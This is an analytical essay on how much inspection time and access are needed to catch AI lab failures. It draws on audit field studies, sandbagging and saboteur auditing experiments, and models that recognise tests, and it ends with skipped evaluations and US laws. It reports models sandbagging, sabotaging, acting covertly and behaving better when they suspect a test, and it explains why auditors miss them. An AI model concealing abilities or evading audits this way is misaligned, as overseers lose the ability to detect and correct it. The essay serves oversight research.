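In the factory audits, teams reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer. A randomised trial of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat found a far larger effect (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and under the usual system each plant chose and paid its own. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

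For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

Under the old rules, auditors reported at most 7 of every 59 violating plants, or about 12 percent. An 80 percent cut in false passes would raise the detection rate to about 82 percent. The auditors had much the same task before and after, so longer visits can't be the main explanation for the gain. Because the trial changed several rules at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the pay and how much from the repeat measurements. AI evaluators face some of the same pressure when the lab they inspect selects them and sets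 their terms.

A second trial by the same economists, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), tested whether more frequent visits would help. The state regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random half of 960 plants and made the extra visits at random times. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the rest. The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator's staff chose themselves, and the economists estimated from a model that a targeted inspection cut three times as much pollution as a random one. When staff chose, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

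This supports the view that inspectors should spend more time where the risk is higher, provided they have some knowledge of where that is. Gujarat's regulators had years of local experience with these plants, but nobody has comparable experience of which AI teams cut corners.

### Fewer injuries after inspections

Inspections can also prevent failures that the inspector never sees. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some sites in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected sites, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

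A later study by the same three researchers found that federal inspections had a similar effect, reducing serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. It also estimated that better targeting of inspections could have prevented about twice as many injuries.

Neither study measures detection. Injuries may have fallen because inspectors found hazards and employers fixed them, or because the visit made managers more careful. The second possibility matters because inspectors see little of what a site does. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites an old estimate by NRC managers that their inspectors see about 5 percent of a plant's activities in a year. It argues that each finding therefore requires fixing both the fault and the internal checks that missed it. At the example lab, an inspector who finds a test run on the wrong checkpoint should also ask why the reviewer who approved the release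 didn't notice.

### How much time each factor is worth

The formula for reading a sample of records can be used to roughly compare these factors with hours. The recognition rate, q, and the sample size appear in it only as a product, so an inspector can make up for a lower q by reading proportionally more records, until the records run out. The table starts from an inspection of 181 records, which takes 9 person-weeks, and treats each difference as if it came entirely from recognition.

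| Difference between inspections | Effect on what inspectors record | Extra person-weeks to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced factory audit instead of unannounced | 3 percent less (may be chance) | 0.3 |
| Auditor has visited the factory before | 4 percent less | 0.4 |
| Factory pays instead of the buyer | 8 percent less | 0.8 |
| Sixth kitchen of the day instead of the first | 15 percent less | 1.6 |
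| Returning restaurant inspector instead of a new one | 21 percent less (raw gap) | 2.4 |
| Lenient FDA investigator instead of a strict one | 38 percent less (sanctions) | 5.7 |
| Gujarat auditor under the old rules instead of the new | about 86 percent less | not possible with 400 records |

The auditors' incentives, combined with the threat of a recheck, had by far the largest effect, followed by the choice of inspector. Notice had the smallest effect, although an announced factory audit gave managers several weeks to fix violations. The Gujarat result is also the only one in the table from a randomised trial. It concerns auditors who were willing to report false figures, which extra hours would not have changed.

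None of these studies varied the length of a visit at random. The Danish inspectors always had two days for their checks. In the factory audits, larger teams reported more violations, but the company sent larger teams to larger factories. Bradley, Brisbin and Murphy (1980), of Sandia Laboratories, examined whether the hours that the NRC put into each kind of inspection matched that kind's potential to detect conditions that contribute significantly to risk. They found no reason for fundamental changes, but they assessed only how the NRC divided its hours and did not measure how many faults inspectors found per hour.

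The field studies don't support a general rate of faults found per hour. Even a carefully measured rate would be hard to apply to another site, because it depends on how many faults there are to find. An inspector who finds one fault in a week might be at a site with 20 hard-to-spot faults or one with 2 easy ones. To plan an inspection, the inspector needs λ, the rate at which a search finds a particular fault that is still hidden.

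Two teams working separately at an AI lab could estimate λ, the rate at which inspectors detect a fault. If the team that found 12 of an estimated 20 faults spent 5 person-weeks searching at random with full access, then 1 − e^(−5λ) = 0.6, and λ is about 0.18 per person-week. This estimate would be too high if both teams tended to miss the same faults, and it would apply only to the kinds of fault they looked for.

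## Hidden dangerous capabilities: how many tests and how much access

How long it takes to find a hidden capability depends on what is needed to reveal it. If a standard test is enough, the inspector only has to run it. At the example lab, each of the 8 safety tests for a release takes half a day, so running them all takes 4 working days. If the model shows the capability only with better tools, more attempts or some extra training, the inspector has to provide them. The time then depends on the inspector's skill and on what the lab lets the inspector do to the model.

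The hardest abilities to find are those that the model or its makers conceal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a lab could also cause sandbagging by mistake, if it tries to train away a dangerous ability but only suppresses it.

### The rule of three

A model that does something dangerous only once in thousands of uses can pass a test by luck. Suppose each use has the same small chance p of producing the behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all come out clean is

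(1 − p)^n

A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs this to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who runs n trials and never sees a behaviour can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses at that confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 by the exact calculation). A tester who stops at 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of missing it.

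Software can run 30,000 trials quickly, but somebody has to judge the answers. At one minute each, this takes 500 hours, or 12.5 person-weeks. A second model can screen the answers first, but it will miss some bad ones and flag some harmless ones. If it detects 60 percent of the bad answers, the tester needs 50,000 trials instead of 30,000. If it also flags 1 percent of the harmless answers, a person has to check about 500 of them, which takes 2 person-weeks at ten minutes each.

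Even then, the behaviour could occur many times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that models in public use answer billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a behaviour with a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would occur almost 100,000 times a day. The tester would need 3 billion clean trials to show that it occurs less than once a day.

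### Why test prompts are not a random sample of use

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the test prompts resemble real requests. Both assumptions often fail.

Testers often write a few hundred prompts and run each one many times. Suppose a model always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A tester who runs 30,000 different prompts, drawn at random from real use, has a 95 percent chance of finding the behaviour. A tester who runs 300 such prompts 100 times each gets the same number of answers but has only a 3 percent chance of finding it.

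Test prompts also differ from real ones. Testers write prompts they expect to cause trouble, so a test may bring out a behaviour more often than ordinary use would. If it does so ten times as often, the tester needs 3,000 trials instead of 30,000. But a criminal who adapts to the model's answers, or a customer who connects it to a new tool, may produce situations that no tester imagined. If the behaviour is ten times rarer in the test than in use, the tester needs 300,000 trials. Which of these applies depends on how people will use the model, and before release the tester can only guess that from earlier models or a small trial.

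### Forecasting rarer behaviour

Jones and colleagues found a way to use fewer prompts by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the dangerous behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmless answer once might produce a dangerous one if somebody tried it a thousand times.

Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and these follow a pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, roughly,

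−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

An invented example shows how the forecast works. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 10 each have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest one has a probability of 1 in 10^4. The exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the riskiest prompt in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although the tester may never have seen a bad answer.

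To test the method, Jones and colleagues asked models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 prompts was to get a bad answer, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings the figure was 72 percent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a tester who only counted bad answers and found none would have had no forecast.

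The saving depends partly on access. When a tester can see the probability the model assigns to each word, one pass through the model gives the probability of a particular dangerous answer. A tester who sees only the text has to estimate it by sampling answers to each prompt repeatedly. In a smaller experiment of that kind, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in all.

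The method accounts for the number of uses but not for differences between test prompts and real ones, because Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source. They also tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. A forecast for billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further.

### The effort of elicitation

If a model shows an ability only with help, repeating the same test adds little, so the tester has to change the conditions. The simplest change is to allow more attempts. A model that solves a hacking problem 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and the higher figure is the one that matters if an attacker can try five times.

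The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities. Their elicitation must at least match what people likely to misuse the model could do, and they must test the model with the kinds of tools its users will have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported efforts with this requirement. It records, for example, hacking tests with flexible limits on how much a model may write and weapons-related tests that allow five attempts.

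Matching an attacker's effort could take testers months. The Code's rules on protecting model weights describe a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. In three months, a group that size could spend about 130 person-weeks trying to misuse a model. A team of four testers would need more than seven months to do the same amount of work.

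Testers can make up some of the difference if the lab gives them more access than an attacker would have. They can work on a version of the model without safety filters, so they spend no time getting around refusals, and they can train the model on the task.

### Searching models with planted flaws

Researchers can learn how often auditors miss a hidden flaw by planting one in a model and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a model whose hidden objective was to score well by exploiting errors in the system that graded it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had no harmless models to examine, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

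Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to an automated auditor, an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and examine its internal workings. The auditor found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. With four fully independent runs, the chance of at least one success would already be 43 percent, so the many runs probably failed in similar ways, or the system that pooled them sometimes overlooked the right answer.

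The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, which Taylor and colleagues describe, was much harder for the auditors. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a weaker model on some or all of the tests. The other three were harmless. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, to cause false alarms. The auditors, a team of three or four, did not know which models were sandbagging.

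The testers first spent 160 hours, or 4 person-weeks, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and monitoring the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, and wrote in their report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were also more than 90 percent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging.

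The auditors then had another 80 hours, this time with permission to train the models. They identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared one of the harmless models, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagging model, so they ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got far better results in an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally reviews such audits had two hours to reach a verdict and judged all five models correctly.

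These saboteurs had no training in hiding from an audit, and some wrote openly about planning sabotage. Even so, the automated auditor's summary exposed only one of the three. The auditor had found clear evidence against the other two, but averaging across thousands of transcripts hid it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for strange or harmful behaviour. An inspector who received only the summary would have missed those two saboteurs.

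AuditBench is a collection of test models that lets researchers repeat this kind of search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With chat alone, it identified the trait in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another model to write varied plain-text openings, outside the chat format, for the test model to continue.

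The table compares the experiments. A harmless model counts as a false alarm if the auditors thought it was more likely than not to have a planted flaw.

| Experiment | Auditors and time | Access | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging game, first part | 3–4 people, 160 hours in total | Prompts and internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging game, second part | The same people, 80 more hours | Also training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
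| Open saboteurs | 1 person, 2 hours, with an automated auditor | About 2,100 transcripts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Hidden objective | Automated auditor | Chat, training data and internal workings | 13 percent of single runs; 42 percent when pooled | No harmless models |
| AuditBench | Automated auditor, 25,000 tokens of its own writing per run | Chat, with or without one extra tool | 35.5 percent with chat; 58 percent with the best tool | Not scored |

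The AuditBench figures are generous because the auditor could make ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any of them was right. An inspector who reported ten suspicions about every model could raise nine false alarms even on a successful run.

The experiments with people involve too few models to give a detection rate. Finding one of two flaws is consistent with a true detection rate from about 1 to 99 percent. Finding three of three shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is above 37 percent, because an auditor with a 37 percent chance of finding each flaw would find all three one time in twenty.

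### Exchanging time for access

AuditBench gives a rough estimate of how many runs a better tool can save on a single model. One of the traits it tests for is scepticism about laws that regulate AI. On one version of the model with this trait, the auditor identified the trait in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. If runs are independent, the auditor needs 47 runs with chat alone for a 95 percent chance of identifying the trait at least once, and only two with the tool.

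But the auditor did even better, at 15 out of 16, with a tool that needs no access to the model's internals. The tool supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. For a trait that made the model praise Anthropic's researchers and nobody else, none of the tools that read the model's internals helped, while a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed it almost every time. The auditor therefore gained most from having the right tool for the trait, but nobody knows the trait in advance.

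No tool helped much on the AuditBench models that had the strongest training against confession and no training on documents about their trait. The average success rate was 22 percent, and the best tool added about 2 percentage points over chat. Tools that read the models' internals made the auditor slightly worse, partly because they gave it false leads. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

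A newer method looks more promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that further training a small part of the model exposed the hidden trait in all seven AuditBench models the researchers tried it on. By the same arithmetic as before, the true success rate is probably above 65 percent.

Training also made the largest difference in the sandbagging game. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, the model recovered its full ability on that test, which hundreds of hours of prompting might never have achieved. Training it on a different test did not work.

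The auditors still needed time to use this access. In the second part of the game, they had 80 hours for 21 combinations of model and test, or less than four hours for each. They didn't finish. They never trained any model on a correct answer to the hacking test, the one test on which Oak sandbagged, and they did no training at all on one of the harmless models. Later analysis suggested that with this training they would probably have detected Oak's sandbagging and cleared the harmless model.

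Training sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, which makes it less reliable for detecting sandbagging. A higher score after training may mean that the model was holding back, or only that it has learned what the test requires. This ambiguity matters less for a decision about release, because if a model can help with a weapon after one example, the lab needs safeguards whether or not the model was hiding the ability. An inspector could therefore report the score after training without determining whether the model was sandbagging.

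### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a short burst of training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops over a whole training run may be spread more widely. Some of their results fit this concern, because the way a trait was planted strongly affected how easily auditors found it. They found traits far more easily in models trained on documents describing the trait than in models trained on examples of it.

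Planted flaws may also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag without reasoning about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might first have to work out when and how, which could leave a trace in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also modelled a dishonest developer, and an accidental flaw could be less well hidden than a deliberately concealed one.

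Some planted flaws may also be too weak to make a fair test. The researchers behind the newer training method first checked whether 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their planted traits. To pass, a model had to show its trait in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven of the 13 passed. The models checked were smaller versions of those in the main AuditBench experiment, so the result doesn't directly explain the auditor's failures there. But it suggests that an auditor can fail partly because there is little to find.

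Success rates from these experiments may be a poor guide to how often an inspector would find a hidden weapons capability. Most of the experiments planted a habit or a goal, which shows in the model's behavior. Only the sandbagging game hid an ability, and it used general tests of reasoning, coding and hacking with known right answers. An inspector testing whether a model can help with biological weapons has to judge open-ended answers, and often can't safely check whether they would work.

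### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model queries and read its answers. White-box access, to the model's weights and internal activity, also lets them attack it more effectively, interpret its workings and train it further. The sandbagging game supports the argument about training, since training on a single worked example recovered an ability in Cedar that 160 hours of other methods had missed. AuditBench gives less support to the argument about interpretation, at least for automated auditors.

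*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It stresses that black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy for auditors to repeat, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that black-box results are certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That may be true of many systems, but not of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

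Developers have their own reasons for limiting access. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders should receive only the minimum information they need, because labs have to protect their training data and model weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. The Forum also wants assessors to prove that they can keep secrets before they receive any. It adds that few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity.

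These are good reasons for not sending the weights to an outside office, but weaker reasons for refusing to let inspectors train or examine a model on the lab's own computers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, suggests isolated environments for this purpose. It asks for access to the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, permission to train it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the lab's own testers have, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because its work depends on such access, but its proposal gives a lab a clear standard that an inspector can check.

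Under the EU Code, testing teams and independent external evaluators should have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the lab a lot of room to decide which of these to provide.

### Models that recognise a test

Extra test time helps less if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. According to Apollo Research, several models released in 2026, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote during testing that they might be in a test.

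A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, so Apollo and OpenAI tested whether an older model, o3, did. They edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then acted covertly. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary black-box tester could not have run this experiment, because it requires being able to edit the model's reasoning.

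The effect on inspection time depends on how the model's suspicion varies between tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in a random 16 percent of trials and always behaves well when it does. The tester then needs about 36,000 trials instead of 30,000 to rule out a behaviour that otherwise occurs once in 10,000 uses. If suspicion suppressed the behaviour as much as it did in o3, where the rate nearly doubled without suspicion, the tester would need about 55,000. Both numbers are feasible. But if the model recognises some artificial feature in every test, the behaviour never appears, however many trials the tester runs.

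A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model wrote about being tested in 0.8 percent. Using another tool later, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16 percent of the time. An inspector who reads only the written reasoning would therefore miss most of the affected trials.

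Anthropic has also suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in two models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do this too. They could then run each test once with the signals and once without, which would tell them more than running the ordinary test twice, because it would show whether the model was hiding something when it recognised a test. Inspectors can also study records of real use, in which the model has less reason to suspect a test.

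### Twenty business days

The EU Code requires enough time to design, run, debug and analyse the tests. It sets no fixed minimum, but gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. Some recent arrangements with outsiders were similar in length, such as METR's three-week exercises and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. Neither was a standard pre-release test, and the number of days alone doesn't show how many people worked on the model or what they could do to it.

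A team of four has 16 person-weeks in 20 business days. At the example lab, they might spend them on one release as follows:

| Task | Assumptions | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Run the standard tests | 8 tests, half a day each | 0.8 |
| Train the model on each test and retest it | 8 tests, two days each | 3.2 |
| Look for five rare behaviours | 50,000 trials each; 2 person-weeks to check flagged answers | 10 |
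| Look for concealed abilities | Whatever time remains | 2 |

Each retest gets two days, four times what the auditors in the sandbagging game had for each combination, because those auditors ran out of time. They had 6 person-weeks for five models, or 1.2 per model, so the 2 person-weeks that remain here are only a little more. If the lab refused to let the team train the model, the team could move 3.2 person-weeks to the search for concealed abilities, but it would lose the method that worked best in that search.

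One tester has only 4 person-weeks in the 20 days, which is just enough for the standard tests and the retests after training. That leaves no time to check for rare behaviours or concealment. The Code requires adequate staffing but doesn't specify a number.

The example lab releases a model about every four weeks, so testing each one for 20 business days would keep a team busy for 240 days a year. The exemption for models that are as safe as an earlier one would reduce this, if the lab's comparison is sound. A team that stays from one release to the next can also reuse its tests and worked examples, which would leave more time to search for hidden capabilities.

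Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission can start enforcing the Act for these models on 2 August 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025. The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless a model is as safe as an earlier one. This gives outsiders more time to find a rare or well-hidden ability, although the public may already be using the model by the time they find it.

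## Skipped evaluations: checking a short list completely

An inspector can find most skipped evaluations by comparing the tests that the lab's policy requires with the tests that its staff ran. A hidden capability is harder to find, and an inspector may search for months without finding it. At the example lab, the list of required tests has only 96 entries, so it is quick to read. The main difficulties are getting a list that the lab hasn't edited and finishing before release day.

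### Five ways to miss a required test

| What happened | Example | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The test never ran | No biology test for the June release | A release log with no matching entry in the test log |
| It ran late | Release on 3 June, test on 10 June | Dates in the two logs |
| It ran on another checkpoint | Staff tested the 1 March version and released a later one | Fingerprints of the weights in the two logs |
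| It ran too weakly to count | One attempt per problem where the policy requires ten | Test settings and transcripts, or a stronger rerun |
| It ran, but the result is missing from the report | Two hacking tests, with only the lower score published | The computing cluster's job log, compared with the report |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the weights. It changes if any weight changes. Inspectors need the fingerprint because engineers can give two different checkpoints the same name.

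A weak or unreported test isn't skipped in the narrow sense used so far, but the effect is similar because whoever approves the release lacks some of the evidence the policy promised.

### Starting from the releases

Suppose an inspector asks the example lab for its test files and receives 95. The inspector could read all 95, find nothing wrong and still not learn that the lab skipped a 96th test.

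Financial auditors call this the problem of completeness. A company that wants to look healthy may leave a debt out of its books, and an auditor can't find that debt by sampling from the books. The auditor therefore starts with outside records, such as suppliers' statements, and checks that each debt they show is also in the books. To catch the opposite error, an entry for something that doesn't exist, the auditor starts with entries in the books and looks for evidence to support them.

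An inspector at the example lab can check the releases against the test log, and the recorded test runs against the report. For the first check, the inspector lists the 8 tests required for each of the 12 releases, then looks for a log entry to match each of the 96 rows. This exposes tests that never ran, ran late or ran on the wrong checkpoint. For the second check, the inspector takes every test run that the cluster recorded, say 120 because staff repeated some tests, and looks for its result in the report. Any missing result needs an explanation. The run may have crashed, or someone may have left out a score they didn't like.

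As with training changes, the list should come from outside the team under inspection. For public releases, the inspector can compile it from announcements and from the models that customers can select. Models that only staff use are harder to list, because the inspector needs the lab's internal records of which checkpoints answered employees' requests. If the policy also requires the 8 tests before wide internal use, and 6 models a year go into such use without being released to the public, the full list has 144 tests. An inspector who worked only from public releases would miss 48 of them.

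### Checking all 96

If one of the 96 tests is missing, an inspector must check 92 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding the gap, based on the sample-size formula used earlier. Leaving out the other four would save very little time, so the inspector should check them all. At an assumed 1.5 hours each, this takes 144 hours, or 3.6 person-weeks. The time per test is shorter than the half-day allowed earlier for an item of any kind because the inspector only compares dates, settings and fingerprints. The longer list of 144 tests takes 5.4 person-weeks.

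A lab gains less by withholding records about skipped evaluations than about other failures. If the inspector can't see a log for a required test, that test stays on the list of exceptions until the lab produces one. So if the list of releases is complete, restricted access tends to cause false alarms rather than hide skipped tests.

An inspector with very little time can check one test for each release. This takes 18 hours and is certain to expose a release that nobody tested at all, but if just one test is missing, the chance of finding it is only 1 in 8.

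### Repeating some of the tests

If somebody invents a result and a matching log, the inspector has to rerun the test on the same checkpoint to catch it. If running a test takes half a day and comparing the answers with the lab's takes another half, repeating two randomly chosen tests from every release, or 24 a year, takes 4.8 person-weeks.

If five of the year's 96 results are false and each belongs to a different release, the inspector has a 1 − 0.75^5, or 76 percent, chance of repeating at least one of them. With only one false result, the chance is 25 percent. To be sure of repeating it, the inspector would have to repeat all 96 tests, which takes 19 person-weeks.

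It is also hard to detect a slightly altered score by rerunning the evaluation. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of 200 problems. The scores from two runs will differ by 9 percentage points or more about one time in twenty, just by chance. An inspector who gets 36 percent when the lab reported 30 therefore can't tell whether anyone changed the number.

An exact rerun also won't expose a weak test, because it repeats the weakness. To find one, the inspector needs stronger elicitation than the lab used. At two days per test, as in the previous section, this takes another 9.6 person-weeks for the same 24 tests.

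| Check | Number | Time for each | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match every required test to its log | 96 | 1.5 hours | 3.6 |
| Match every test run to the report | 120 | half an hour | 1.5 |
| Repeat a sample of tests exactly | 24 | 1 day | 4.8 |
| Retest the same sample with stronger methods | 24 | 2 days | 9.6 |
| Total | | | 19.5 |

The whole programme takes less time than the 27 person-weeks METR spent at Anthropic. Running tests takes up three-quarters of the programme's time, and the part most likely to find a missing test takes less than four weeks.

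### Disputes at named developers

Much of what outsiders know about possible lapses comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compares what AI companies publish with what they promised. It has no inside access, and the companies dispute its main allegations.

Its broadest complaint concerns missing results. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with California's SB 53, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The allegation appeared in the press on 14 September, less than two weeks after Astra's release but about three months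 after the preview's.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under that framework. The Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff never assigned the tiers or assigned them and left them out of the reports. An inspector with access to the assessment files could probably find out in a day.

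Another dispute is about which model a company tested. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that the Midas Project asked Google where these evaluations were. Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

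A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that the public used a new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. That's plausible but unproven, since giving a model more time to reason can also raise its score. Comparing the fingerprints of the two sets of weights would show whether Google had changed the model.

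xAI missed a deadline of its own. Gallagher reports that it published a reasonably complete safety framework in August 2025, six months late. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. In this case xAI had a test result, and the dispute was over whether it counted.

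Outsiders have much less to read about models that only staff use. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Fortune (2026) quoted two critics who thought an internally deployed model had met the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's policy requires additional safeguards at that level before development continues. The critics could raise the issue only because OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

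These cases are weak evidence of how often labs skip tests. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and it can find only the gaps visible in public documents. A lab that invented a result and published it neatly would pass its checks.

### What the laws require

California and New York make a developer's own promises enforceable. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow its published framework and report on its risk assessments. It must publish summaries of the assessments and their results before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months.

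New York's rules, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are nearly the same, but they require the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail". They take effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce them, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Neither state requires an independent audit.

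The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to follow a published framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year from that date, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

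This is enough access for the 96-test check, but the law doesn't require auditors to start from an independent list of releases. It requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and to report whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor who found one missing test among 96 might still report substantial compliance. The report must describe any material deviation, so the public may hear about the missing test only if the auditor considers it material.

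The European Union's voluntary code of practice usually requires outside evaluators to see a model before its release. But evaluators who run their own tests don't necessarily check whether the lab ran all the tests it promised.

### Whether a yearly audit comes in time

A yearly audit would usually find a lapse only after the model's release. If the example lab's releases are spread evenly over the year and the auditor starts when the year ends, the average release is already 26 weeks old. One person needs 3.6 weeks to check the tests, and Illinois then gives the developer up to 30 days to publish the findings. If the developer takes all 30 days, the public would learn of a skipped test about 34 weeks after the release on average. By then the lab would have released seven or eight more models.

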